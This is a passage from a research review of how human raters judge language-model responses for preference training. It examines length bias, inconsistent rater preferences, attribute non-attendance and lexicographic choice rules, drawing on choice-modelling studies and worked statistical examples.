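The gap between 33.7% and 60.1% makes it doubtful that a reward model favours padding because the raters who trained it did. In ordinary data, raters may choose long responses for their content, and the reward model may learn to associate length with being chosen. It will then reward length even where the extra words add nothing. The omitted-variable problem that affects analyses of rater preferences can therefore also affect reward models.

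Jargon shows the pattern most clearly. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, raters had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. The raters and questions differed between the two sets, but the gap is probably because jargon in ordinary data comes with expertise, which people value.

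It is harder to say where the reward models picked up their preference for longer answers, because length correlated with people's choices about as strongly in the training data as in the controlled pairs. Not all reward models have this preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on school mathematics problems. An older one picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose, and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, in one case by 25 percentage points.

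### When longer answers do win

Lawyers reacted to length quite differently from the Prolific raters. In the follow-up to *JudgmentBench*, 12 lawyers judged 300 pairs again after a language model had made the weaker document in each pair the longer one. If the better document had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the model would lengthen the weaker one to about 1,800, keeping the gap the same size but reversing it. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

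The researchers split this result into two parts. Let $Q$ be the advantage from quality and other differences, and $L$ the advantage from being longer. If length helps the better document as much in the original pairs as it hurts in the new ones, then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437 .$$

Solving these gives $L$ = 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ = 7.0, so about two thirds of the better document's original advantage was associated with length. The better document would have won about 57% of the time if both had been the same length.

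This is consistent with the finding that people reject padding. The rewriter in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* was instructed to change only length, while the model that wrote the new legal documents could fill the extra space with analysis. The lawyers may have been rewarding that analysis, but there is weak evidence that they also used length as a rough signal. In the original pairs, the better, longer document won 64% of the time when the gap was under about 340 words and 66% when it was over about 960. If the lawyers had been weighing the additional content, a much larger gap should have mattered more. In MultiPref, very long responses also had little more advantage than moderately long ones.

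Length can also make people trust an answer more without helping them judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people a language model's answers to difficult questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The same answer could come with a long explanation, a short one or none, and with wording that expressed high, medium or low confidence. For one of the models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing.

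These explanations contained real reasoning, but they did not help the participants, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to check it. Longer written explanations did help in the 2020 experiment, so this may depend on the task. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports a similar habit among people who evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. They tended to rate dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. These raters do weigh length and references, as the compensatory rule assumes, but they treat them as signs of a quality they have not checked.

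### Whether raters have preferences at all

All these experiments assume that raters have preferences to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such people had a non-attitude, meaning that they answered, perhaps to be cooperative, without having an opinion. Later psychologists found that people often have constructed preferences, which they form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

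Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether raters in preference datasets scored similar items consistently. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical items, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 pairs of similar prompts (36%).

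In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. For example, one person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A rater could see that answer as balanced or evasive. Four more looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases and rest on the researchers' judgement of which topics people could have preferences about.

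Some PluriHarms prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of raters' paired scores on these differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When one prompt was clearly worse than the other, 7.9% of the paired scores were in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

Less consistent raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, and removing the highly inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this large effect may be an artefact. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent, so selecting for consistency may also select for severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models. They also accept that many comparisons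 of two concrete responses, especially when one is clearly better, probably reflect stable preferences.

Constructed preferences are the greater worry for length and formatting. A rater who forms a judgement on the spot will use whatever stands out, and the length and layout of a response are visible before the rater starts reading. The weight raters give these features could change if the instructions drew attention to something else.

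The usual reply comes from the random utility model, in which some inconsistency is normal. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the log-odds are 1.1, which indicates a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be reasonable, except when raters have no preference or their choices vary systematically with something irrelevant, such as the wording of a question or the order of the responses.

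Random answers alone can't explain why longer responses win, because they only pull the result toward 50%. If three in ten MultiPref votes had been coin flips, raters would have had to choose the long response in 83% of the rest to produce the observed 73%. The length pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* show that a preference can be detected despite a lot of noise. The published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six, which is less than coin flips would produce, perhaps because some votes were ties. Yet the majority chose the shorter response in two thirds of the pairs. If all the pairs were alike, each rater would have chosen the shorter response about 61% of the time.

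### What counts as a bias

Whether preferring long answers is a bias depends on what raters are supposed to provide. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make this explicit.

If raters are there to report their own taste, as a sample of the public, their preference for long answers is a finding, and the main concern is whether they resemble the people who will use the model. If developers instead want evidence about quality, a rater who picks a padded answer over a better short one has made an error, but a rater who picks a long answer because it covers more has not. Raters may also have the authority to decide how the model should behave, like a small legislature. Their choice then counts because of whom they represent, and an objection to it would have to concern how developers selected them or counted their votes.

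Coyne also describes a role in which raters try to choose as the developers would. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. For such raters, a sincere preference for long answers would be a mistake if the researchers did not share it.

Participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues had to estimate whether answers were correct, so the effect of length on their confidence was clearly a bias. If they had been asked which explanation they enjoyed more, the same preference would not have been an error. The question can also affect which answer people prefer. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), people compared several versions of advice on personal problems. When they judged which was best overall, Reddit comments that a language model had expanded from an average of 113 words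 to 317 came first. When they judged long-term benefit, advice that GPT-4o had written and a language model had revised came first, and the expanded comments came third out of four.

Many instructions leave "helpful" open to interpretation. One rater may take it to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. A rater who always takes it to mean informative could pass every consistency test and still prefer longer answers than the developers intended. Coyne suggests this ambiguity may partly explain why raters often disagree.

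Engineers who try to remove length bias also have to decide whether raters are wrong to prefer longer answers. Zhao and colleagues train a reward model so that its scores are as unrelated to length as possible. They treat the preference for longer answers as a flaw in the data, which is reasonable if raters reward padding. But if raters choose longer answers because they cover more, making scores unrelated to length would discard some of the evidence about quality in the raters' choices.

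## The view that raters ignore some attributes

People in choice experiments often seem to ignore some attributes, even when the survey lists each one in a labelled row. Raters may do the same with model responses, contrary to the compensatory rule's assumption that people notice every attribute.

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s on bounded rationality, which holds that people choose sensibly within limits on their time, attention and mental capacity. Lew and Whitehead, in *Attribute Non-Attendance as an Information Processing Strategy in Stated Preference Choice Experiments*, trace how economists applied it to surveys. In 2004, DeShazo and Fermo argued that people take in information piece by piece and stop when the next piece would take more effort than it is worth. An attribute can therefore matter to someone without affecting their choice, because learning about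 it would take too much effort.

### Asking people what they ignored

Hensher, Rose and Greene (2005) ran one of the first studies of attribute non-attendance. They had commuters choose between trips that differed in travel time and cost, then asked them which attributes they had ignored. In an early draft of this work, *Information Processing Strategies in Stated Choice Studies*, Hensher (2004) explains that researchers had long suspected people of ignoring attributes but kept fitting models as if everyone used all of them.

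If a commuter reported ignoring an attribute, the researchers set its weight to zero for that commuter. This lowered the estimates of willingness to pay for a faster trip, which is the weight on travel time divided by the weight on money. Hensher hoped that people had ignored attributes because they were irrelevant to them, but accepted that some may have done so just to make the task easier.

This approach, known as stated non-attendance, works only if people accurately report what they ignored. Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, checked this with 205 Sydney drivers who were not commuting. Each driver chose 16 times among a current route and two alternatives, then marked the attributes they had ignored. Hess and Hensher estimated separate weights for the ignored attributes instead of setting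 them to zero.

| Attribute | Drivers who said they ignored it | Weight among the other drivers | Weight among those who said they ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in free-flowing traffic | 13% | −0.081 | −0.093 |
| Time in slow traffic | 16% | −0.100 | −0.058 |
| Running cost | 29% | −0.432 | −0.192 |
| Toll | 9% | −0.473 | −0.184 |
| Variability of travel time | 30% | −0.007 | −0.015 |

All five weights in the last column are clearly different from zero, whereas they would all be zero if the drivers had really ignored these attributes. Drivers who said they ignored tolls were about 40% as sensitive to them as other drivers. Those who said they ignored free-flowing time or variability were no less sensitive to it than anyone else.

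Hess and Hensher suggest two reasons why drivers' reports of ignoring an attribute may be inaccurate. Drivers gave one answer covering all 16 choices, so a driver who ignored tolls in only some of them couldn't report that accurately. Other drivers may have said they ignored an attribute when they meant that it didn't matter much.

They later modeled the second possibility in *Making use of respondent reported processing information to understand attribute importance* (Hess and Hensher, 2013). In the model, each attribute has an unobserved level of importance to each person. When that level is low, the person is more likely to report ignoring the attribute and gives it less weight when choosing. A rater's statement that "I didn't look at the formatting" would then be some evidence that formatting mattered less to that rater, but no reason to set its weight to zero.

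### Estimating non-attendance from choices

Researchers can instead infer non-attendance from the choices themselves. Hess and Hensher tried this on the same drivers by estimating the weight each driver gave to each attribute. They classified a driver as ignoring an attribute if the uncertainty about the weight was more than twice the size of the weight, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary.

The two methods often picked out different people. For variability, 30% of drivers said they had ignored it and 29% appeared to ignore it in their choices, but only 9% were in both groups. That is about the overlap one would expect if the two methods were unrelated (0.30 × 0.29 = 0.09). None of the 32 drivers who said they ignored time in slow traffic appeared to ignore it in their choices.

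Most researchers who infer non-attendance use a latent class model. It assumes that each person belongs to an unobserved class and that each class uses a different set of attributes. Since a person can either use or ignore each of $K$ attributes, there are $2^K$ possible classes. With length, formatting and accuracy, there are eight classes, ranging from raters who use all three attributes to raters who use none and so choose at random.

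Let $\lambda_{sk}$ be 1 if class $s$ uses attribute $k$ and 0 if it does not. The probability of all the choices that rater $n$ made is

$$L_n = \sum_{s=1}^{2^K} \pi_s \prod_{t=1}^{T} P\left(y_{nt} \mid \lambda_{s1}\beta_1, \dots, \lambda_{sK}\beta_K\right),$$

where $\pi_s$ is the share of people in class $s$, $y_{nt}$ is the rater's choice in comparison $t$, and $P$ is the logit formula. The product runs over all $T$ of the rater's comparisons because the model assumes that a person stays in one class throughout. The sum averages over the classes because the analyst doesn't know which one is right. A computer then searches for the weights and shares that make everyone's choices most probable. The weight $\beta_k$ is the same in every class that uses attribute $k$, an assumption that causes trouble later.

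The number of shares grows quickly. Five attributes give 32 classes and 31 shares to estimate (the last follows from the others), and ten attributes give 1,023. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, use a simplification that needs only one number per attribute. Let $a_k$ be the share of people who attend to attribute $k$, and assume that ignoring one attribute does not make a person any more or less likely to ignore another. Then

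$$\pi_s = \prod_{k=1}^{K} a_k^{\lambda_{sk}} (1-a_k)^{1-\lambda_{sk}} .$$

If raters attend to each attribute independently, and 90% attend to length, 80% to formatting and 30% to accuracy, then the class that uses length and formatting but not accuracy contains 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about half of all raters. In their own surveys, Hess and colleagues found that assuming independence made the fit only slightly worse and the estimates more stable. The assumption may work less well for raters of model responses, because someone who skims is likely to miss both a false claim and a gap in the argument.

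Some studies using latent class models have estimated that most respondents ignored at least one attribute. *Investigating attribute non-attendance and its consequences in choice experiments* (Lagarde, 2012) studied health workers in Ghana who chose between hypothetical changes to clinical guidelines. It estimated that fewer than 3% used every attribute and that most used only one or two. Two other studies examined what people would pay for landscape improvements in Ireland. According to Hess and colleagues, the estimates imply that 90% of respondents ignored the cost in *Modelling attribute non-attendance in choice experiments for rural landscape valuation* (Scarpa, Gilbride and colleagues, 2009), and 61% in *Non-attendance to attributes in environmental choice analysis* (Campbell, Hensher and Scarpa, 2011).

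These figures are on the high side. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) summarises a review of 32 articles in which, on average, 47% of people used every attribute and 30% ignored cost. The share using every attribute ranged from 6% to 100%.

If non-attendance is taken literally, someone who ignores cost would pay any amount for a slightly nicer landscape. People may answer a hypothetical survey this way, since nobody has to pay, but this implication is also a reason to doubt the estimates. Comparing the models' predictions cannot settle the matter either. Lagarde found that allowing for non-attendance improved the fit and changed some of the weights, but the predicted choice probabilities were no different from a standard model's.

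### What six choices can show

These estimates are fragile. For example, suppose a rater compares six pairs of responses that differ only in accuracy and picks the accurate response three times.

If the rater ignores accuracy, every choice is a coin flip, and the probability of this sequence is $0.5^6 = 0.0156$. If the rater has a strong weight of 2 on accuracy, the accurate response wins each comparison with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$, and the probability of the sequence is $0.88^3 \times 0.12^3 = 0.0012$. An analyst who considered both explanations equally likely beforehand should now believe that the rater ignores accuracy with probability

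$$\frac{0.0156}{0.0156 + 0.0012} = 0.93 .$$

That leaves 7% for the strong weight, so six choices are fairly good evidence against it.

Now suppose the alternative is a weak weight of 0.3. The accurate response then wins with probability 0.574, and the probability of the sequence is $0.574^3 \times 0.426^3 = 0.0146$, almost the same as for coin flips. The analyst's beliefs would move only from 50% each to 52% for ignoring accuracy and 48% for caring about it a little. Reaching 95% confidence in the true explanation would take about 265 such pairs on average. The raters in MultiPref judged about 184 pairs each, and those pairs differed in much more than accuracy.

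In the usual latent class model, each rater's weight on an attribute is either zero or one common value. A rater who cares a little about the attribute has to go into one class or the other, and zero is closer to their true weight. Suppose half the raters in a group give accuracy a weight of 2 and the other half give it a weight of 0.3, so nobody ignores it. With six comparisons per rater, the model would estimate that roughly a third of the raters ignore accuracy. With hundreds of comparisons per rater, the estimate would approach a half, so more data would make the error worse.

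### People who care a little

Hess and colleagues made this objection to the whole literature and tested it on three surveys. The first covered 368 rail and bus commuters in Britain, the second 996 British rail commuters, and the third 915 people choosing flights for the Latin American airline LAN. Each person made eight or ten choices among three options.

They first fitted the usual model, in which each attribute's weight is either zero or a single estimated value. They then fitted what they call an exploratory model, which also allows two possible weights for each attribute but estimates both. If a large group ignores an attribute, the lower weight should come out close to zero even though the model doesn't fix it at zero.

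The lower value was clearly different from zero for five of the six attributes in the first survey, three of five in the second and five of seven in the third. The exploratory model also fitted far better. Its log-likelihood was 106 to 137 units higher, when a gain of about 7 would have justified the extra parameters.

For example, the usual model implied that 44% of commuters in the first survey ignored the fare. In the exploratory model, 52% of commuters had a fare weight of −0.85 per pound and the rest had a weight of −11.7. If two trips differed only by £1 in price, commuters in the less sensitive group would choose the more expensive one about 30% of the time, so they responded weakly to price but didn't ignore it. The other commuters would almost never choose the more expensive trip.

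Two values are still a crude description of how much people's tastes vary. Hess and colleagues therefore fitted a third model, which keeps the class at zero but lets the weights of everyone else follow a continuous distribution $f$:

$$L_n = \sum_{s=1}^{2^K} \pi_s \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} P\left(y_{nt} \mid \lambda_{s1}\beta_1, \dots, \lambda_{sK}\beta_K\right) f(\beta)\, d\beta .$$

The integral averages over all the weights that a person in the class might have. They chose the lognormal distribution for $f$, which can give many people weights near zero and a few people weights very far from it. The model can now place people who care only a little in this class instead of the zero class. The table shows how this changed the estimated share of people who ignore some of the attributes.

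| Survey | Attribute | One common weight | Weights that vary between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus commuters | Fare | 44% | 0% |
| | Travel time | 53% | 0% |
| | Crowding | 79% | 0% |
| | Average length of delays | 81% | 48% |
| Rail commuters | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| | Travel time | 42% | 11% |
| | Free wi-fi | 94% | 80% |
| Airline customers | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| | Reserving a regular seat | 13% | 0% |
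| | Refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

The estimates fell for every attribute in all three surveys. They fell most for attributes that nearly every traveller has some reason to care about, such as the fare and the journey time. The estimates for wi-fi and refunds stayed high, which is plausible because many travellers have no use for them. But those travellers may have read the wi-fi row and not wanted wi-fi, which would also give it a weight of zero.

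The right-hand column may be wrong too. A lognormal weight can never be exactly zero, so the model can assign a tiny weight to people who really do ignore an attribute. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distribution affects the result, and that their exploratory model could miss a small group of people who ignore an attribute. An attribute can also look ignored because the survey never varied it enough to change anyone's choice.

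Yoo (2012), in *The confounding effects of consumer heterogeneity on model-based inference of attribute non-attendance*, makes the same objection mathematically and illustrates it with simulated data. Statisticians routinely use a few classes to approximate tastes that vary smoothly across a population. If an attribute has zero weight in one class, that class's estimated share could be the share of people who ignore the attribute, or it could just be part of the approximation.

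People may also respond to some levels of an attribute and not to others. In *Cost thresholds, cut-offs and sensitivities in stated choice analysis* (Campbell, Hensher and Scarpa, 2011), 624 people in Ireland chose between rare-fish conservation schemes that would cost them between €3 and €48 a year. Someone might ignore the difference between €3 and €6 but balk at €48. When the researchers allowed for such thresholds, and for differences in how much people minded paying, almost no one appeared to ignore cost completely. Raters might similarly ignore a 20-word difference in length but not a 300-word one.

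More recent work still finds some non-attendance after these corrections. *When Zeros Count* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz, 2023) compared five models, including some that allowed for both non-attendance and varying tastes, across ten applications. It found non-attendance in all ten applications, even where the choice was simple or the stakes were high.

They also found that overlooking non-attendance distorts estimates of how much tastes vary, in a direction that depends on the attribute. Suppose that everyone who attends to accuracy gives it a weight of 2, and half of raters ignore it. An analyst who leaves out non-attendance will see weights of 0 and 2 and wrongly conclude that tastes differ. But if some people like an attribute and others dislike it, overlooking non-attendance makes tastes look more alike than they are. For example, half of attentive raters might give lists a weight of +2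 and half −2, and adding a large group at zero would reduce the measured variation. This could affect the estimate that 18% of raters in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists.

Hindsley and colleagues think economists have become too relaxed about the problem. Of the 70 recent choice experiments they found in six leading environmental economics journals, only two made serious use of methods for non-attendance. They see the confound as a reason to combine the two kinds of model, because a model of varying tastes does not explicitly represent people who ignore an attribute.

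Their own examples show that this is hard to get right. They refitted data from 485 anglers with only two classes, one that used every attribute and one that used none, and estimated that 45% of the anglers used none. A person who uses no attributes chooses at random, so the second class would also include anglers who were careless or tired, or whose tastes differed from the majority's.

### Shortcut or preference

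Researchers also disagree about why people ignore attributes. *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys* (Hess, 2014) notes that some researchers take ignored attributes as a sign that surveys overload people, so they keep their own surveys very simple, often with just two attributes. But if people ignore attributes because they don't value them, simpler surveys won't change much.

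*Decision heuristic or preference?* describes an attempt to find out whether managers in Britain's National Health Service ignored attributes to save effort or because they did not care about them. The managers chose between packages of support for dealing with doctors whose performance had raised concerns. The analysis covered 330 managers who had contacted the agency that provided such support and 113 who had not. The researchers assumed that experience makes the choice easier, so if managers ignored attributes to save effort, the experienced ones should have ignored fewer.

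Experienced managers ignored more attributes than the others did, and only 5% of them used all five, compared with 17% of the others. Advice, which experienced managers were likely to have received, was ignored by 37% of them and 12% of the others. For clinical assessments, which few in either group had encountered, the gap was under one percentage point. In earlier discussion groups, some managers had explained why they didn't want particular services. One found the agency bureaucratic, and another said they would deal with a doctor's drinking problem internally. The researchers concluded that non-attendance in this survey mostly reflected preferences.

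That seems right for advice, but the test has weaknesses. The researchers gave everyone in a group the same weight on each attribute they used, so experienced managers who valued advice only slightly could have been counted as ignoring it. Experience can also teach people which details they can safely skip. An expert rater who never looks at the formatting of a legal memo may have learned that formatting is a poor guide to quality.

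Whether people ignore an attribute because it is unimportant to them probably varies by attribute as well as by person. Alemu and colleagues surveyed German tourists about fishing sites in Denmark. Among respondents who ignored a given attribute, the share who said it was unimportant to them ranged from 13% to 84%, depending on the attribute.

### What the view predicts for response ratings

Skipping fact-checking may save a rater several minutes, while skipping a row of a table saves a survey respondent only a second or two. A paid annotator also won't suffer the consequences of a wrong answer. If people stop gathering information when the effort outweighs the benefit, non-attendance should be more common in response ratings than in surveys, at least for attributes that take work to assess.

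Some attributes take much more effort to assess than others. The rater can see length, headings, lists, bold text and emojis before reading the response. Tone and refusals are usually clear from the first few sentences. Judging relevance or vagueness requires an ordinary reading of the whole response. To judge accuracy, the rater has to read each claim and either know whether it is true or look it up. Checking a citation means opening the source, and checking code may mean running it. Omissions may take the most effort to notice, since the rater has to work out what the response should have contained.

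The view therefore predicts larger weights on attributes that are cheap to see than raters' values would justify, and smaller weights on costly ones. Suppose that a rater values accuracy at 2 and formatting at 0.5, always sees the formatting, and checks the facts in one comparison out of five. In pairs that differ only in accuracy, the accurate response will win

$$0.2 \times 0.88 + 0.8 \times 0.50 = 58\%$$

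of the time, which gives an estimated weight of 0.31. The rater cares four times as much about accuracy as about formatting, but the estimates would suggest the opposite order.

A rater who always checks accuracy but gives it a weak weight of 0.3 would also produce an estimate very close to 0.31, so collecting more such pairs would not distinguish this rater from one who checks only one comparison in five. Using pairs with errors of different severity might. If an error were ten times as serious, the rater who always checks would have log-odds of 3 and pick the accurate response 95% of the time. The rater who checks one comparison in five would still choose at random in the other four, and so would pick the accurate response at most 60% of the time.

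Another prediction concerns what happens when checking becomes easier, for instance because the responses are short or someone has marked the doubtful claims. The weight on accuracy should rise while the weight on length stays roughly where it was. If raters simply don't value accuracy, making it easier to check should change nothing. (A rater who reads the claim but can't recognise the error would benefit from the marking but not from the shorter text.)

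The estimates from preference datasets fit the view only in part. As the view predicts, raters preferred long clinical answers to short ones even though the long ones were no safer. But raters in HH-RLHF did tend to favour truthful responses, so they can't have ignored accuracy altogether. The view has more trouble explaining emojis, which are among the easiest attributes to see but had almost no weight in Chatbot Arena. Visibility evidently isn't enough to give an attribute much influence. Raters must also care about the attribute, or take it as a sign of something they care about, and their preferences for and against it must not cancel out.

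The view that raters ignore some attributes also doesn't explain why longer responses win. A rater who considers only length could just as well choose the shorter response every time, and raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* usually did choose it when the extra words added little. Eye-tracking can help show which parts of a response raters looked at, but whether they prefer longer or shorter responses must depend on what they value or what they take length to mean.

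## The view that raters decide on one attribute first

A rater may consider several attributes without ever trading one off against another. For example, someone who dislikes refusals might reject any refusal, and compare accuracy only when neither response is one. Choice researchers call this a lexicographic rule because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Under this rule, unlike a compensatory one, no amount of a lower-ranked attribute can make up for a loss on a higher one.

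A lexicographic preference differs from attribute non-attendance because the lower-ranked attributes still decide ties. In *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) contrast it with a dominant preference, in which a person cares about only one attribute. If two responses are equally long, a rater with a dominant preference for length has no reason to choose either, while a lexicographic rater who ranks length first goes on to compare them on the next attribute.

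A lower-ranked attribute may even decide most of the choices. Suppose a rater considers refusals first and accuracy second, and judges 1,000 pairs, 100 of which contain one refusal. The rater rejects the refusal in those 100 and uses accuracy to decide the other 900. Accuracy will look like the main influence on this rater's choices, although it ranks second.

### Related rules

Under a strict length-first rule, one extra word would outweigh any number of factual errors. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky addressed this problem with a model called the lexicographic semiorder, which adds a threshold. A person chooses by the first attribute only if the options differ on it by more than the threshold, and otherwise moves on to the next attribute.

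In 1972 Tversky proposed another rule, elimination by aspects, in which the order of attributes varies from one choice to the next. An aspect is something that an option either has or lacks, such as a list. The person picks an aspect at random, with important aspects more likely to come up, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The person then picks another aspect and continues until one option is left. With two options, only the aspects that one has and the other lacks can make a difference, so

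$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B},$$

where $w_A$ is the total importance of the aspects that only A has, and $w_B$ is the same for B. If only A has a list, with importance 3, and only B is free of errors, with importance 1, then A wins 75% of the time. The rater decides on a single aspect each time, but an analyst who sees only the 75% could easily conclude that the rater weighs lists against errors.

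Take-the-best, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996, is a rule for guessing facts. Someone who wants to know which of two cities is larger might first ask whether either is a national capital. If that doesn't separate them, the person tries the next clue, and stops at the first one that does. The person tries clues in order of validity, which is how often a clue is right when it separates the options.

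A rater who wants the more accurate response but can't check the facts might use length as the first clue in this way, without valuing length itself. Length would have been a very good clue in the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench*, where the longer legal document was nearly always the better one.

### How a consistent rule can produce a cycle

A semiorder can lead to choices that no ranking of the responses can explain. Suppose a rater picks the longer answer if it is more than 50 words longer, and otherwise picks the more accurate one. Answer A has 300 words and an accuracy score of 1, answer B has 260 words and a score of 2, and answer C has 220 words and a score of 3. The rater picks B over A and C over B, but A over C.

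| Pair | Difference in length | Deciding attribute | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 words | Accuracy | B |
| B and C | 40 words | Accuracy | C |
| A and C | 80 words | Length | A |

The rater prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Bradley-Terry scores can't represent this cycle, because each answer would need a higher score than the one it beats. If the rater judges each pair equally often, the best-fitting model gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. An analyst would then think the rater is very erratic, although the rater follows the rule perfectly.

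The threshold causes the cycle. Without it, the rater would always choose the longer answer and would rank A above B and B above C.

Tversky found such cycles in choices between gambles that differed in the chance of winning and the size of the prize. According to Goswami and colleagues, however, more recent experiments don't conclusively support their existence. Cycles in the pooled votes on Chatbot Arena are not good evidence that individuals use semiorders, because majority preferences can cycle even when no individual voter's preferences do.

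### How often people choose on one attribute

In choice experiments, researchers look for people who always choose the option that is best on one particular attribute. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, call this pattern lexicographic answering, whatever the reason for it. They looked for it in three Norwegian surveys. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, did the same with surveys from Denmark, England and Australia. The first four rows of the table come from their study and the other four from the Norwegian one.

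| Respondents | Options | Choices in a row | Lexicographic answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish travellers | Two routes, two attributes | Up to 8 | 16% always cheapest, 6% always fastest |
| South Yorkshire travellers | Current transport or a new tram, four attributes | 12 | 25% always cheapest, 14% always shortest wait or parking search |
| Australian drivers, first survey | Three routes, five attributes | 16 | Always lowest toll: 12% of commuters, 22% of others |
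| Australian drivers, second survey | Three routes, six attributes | 16 | Always lowest toll: 41% of commuters, 48% of others |
| Norwegian car commuters | Two trips, three attributes | 9 | 21–24%, mostly fastest |
| Oslo residents | Two public transport trips, three or four attributes | 6 | 26–33%, mostly cheapest |
| Tønsberg bus passengers | Two trips, three attributes | 6 | 22–30%, mostly cheapest or no change of bus |
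| Tønsberg drivers | Two trips, three attributes | 6 | 41%, nearly all lowest parking fee |

Some of these people probably weighed the attributes and happened to choose the same way each time. Someone who weighs time against cost and takes the cheaper option 80% of the time has a $0.8^6$, or 26%, chance of taking it in six choices out of six. For eight choices the chance is 17%, about the share of Danes who always took the cheapest route. The Norwegians answered several sets of questions, and far fewer of them chose the same way in every set. Only 8% of the car commuters chose the fastest trip in all three sets, and 6% of the Oslo residents chose the cheapest.

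Chance is a poor explanation for the second Australian survey, since a driver who chose the lowest toll 80% of the time would choose it in all 16 choices only 3% of the time. But two routes could share the lowest toll, and the driver could then weigh the other attributes to choose between them. Hess and colleagues also suspect that some drivers opposed tolls on principle and used the survey to protest.

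Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2006), in *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*, asked people to choose between schemes to improve the Irish countryside. The schemes differed in cost and in what they did for wildlife habitats, rivers and lakes, hedgerows and pastures. Afterwards, 564 people reported which attributes they had considered. About a fifth named only one attribute, most often rivers and lakes, while 64% named all five.

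Campbell and colleagues call the simplified choices lexicographic. But a person who considered only rivers and lakes had no other attribute to break a tie with, so these answers are closer to the stated non-attendance of the Sydney drivers, and may be just as inaccurate.

### A rule or a strong preference

Killi and colleagues think most lexicographic answering comes from people who do make trade-offs but were never offered a good enough one. Economists say such people have steep indifference curves, meaning they need a lot of one attribute to make up for a small loss of another.

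The Norwegian surveys usually set the best and worst levels of an attribute at 25% above and below the respondent's own trip. If that trip takes 30 minutes and costs €2, for example, the survey offers trips of 22.5, 30 or 37.5 minutes at €1.50, €2 or €2.50. Accepting a slower trip then saves at most €1 for 7.5 minutes, or €8 an hour. Leaving aside noise and the third attribute, anyone who values time at more than €8 an hour will always choose the faster trip. The same person might well accept the slower one if it saved €20 an hour.

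Hess and colleagues make the same point with a formula. If the faster of two trips costs $\Delta C$ more and saves $\Delta T$ hours, choosing the cheaper trip implies a value of time below $\Delta C/\Delta T$. If someone always chooses the cheaper trip, we learn only that their value of time is below the lowest such ratio in the survey. It could be slightly below that ratio or zero.

How analysts treat these people can greatly change the estimates. When Hess and colleagues dropped the Danes who always took the cheapest route, the estimated value of travel time rose by 48%. When they dropped only those who always took the fastest, it fell by 25%. Dropping these people is reasonable if they were following a rule the model can't represent, but if they simply had strong preferences, it removes both extremes of the population from the sample.

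Killi and colleagues offer evidence that lexicographic answers can reflect strong preferences. Before making any choices, respondents rated how important the difference between the best and worst levels of each attribute was. Among the car commuters, 77% of lexicographic answers came from people who had called the difference in the relevant attribute "very important", compared with 42% among people who made trade-offs. People with higher incomes were more likely to choose on travel time alone, and people with lower incomes were more likely to choose public transport on price alone. Few respondents said they had focused on one attribute to make the task easier. Lexicographic answering also did not increase as the survey went on, as it might have if tired people were simplifying.

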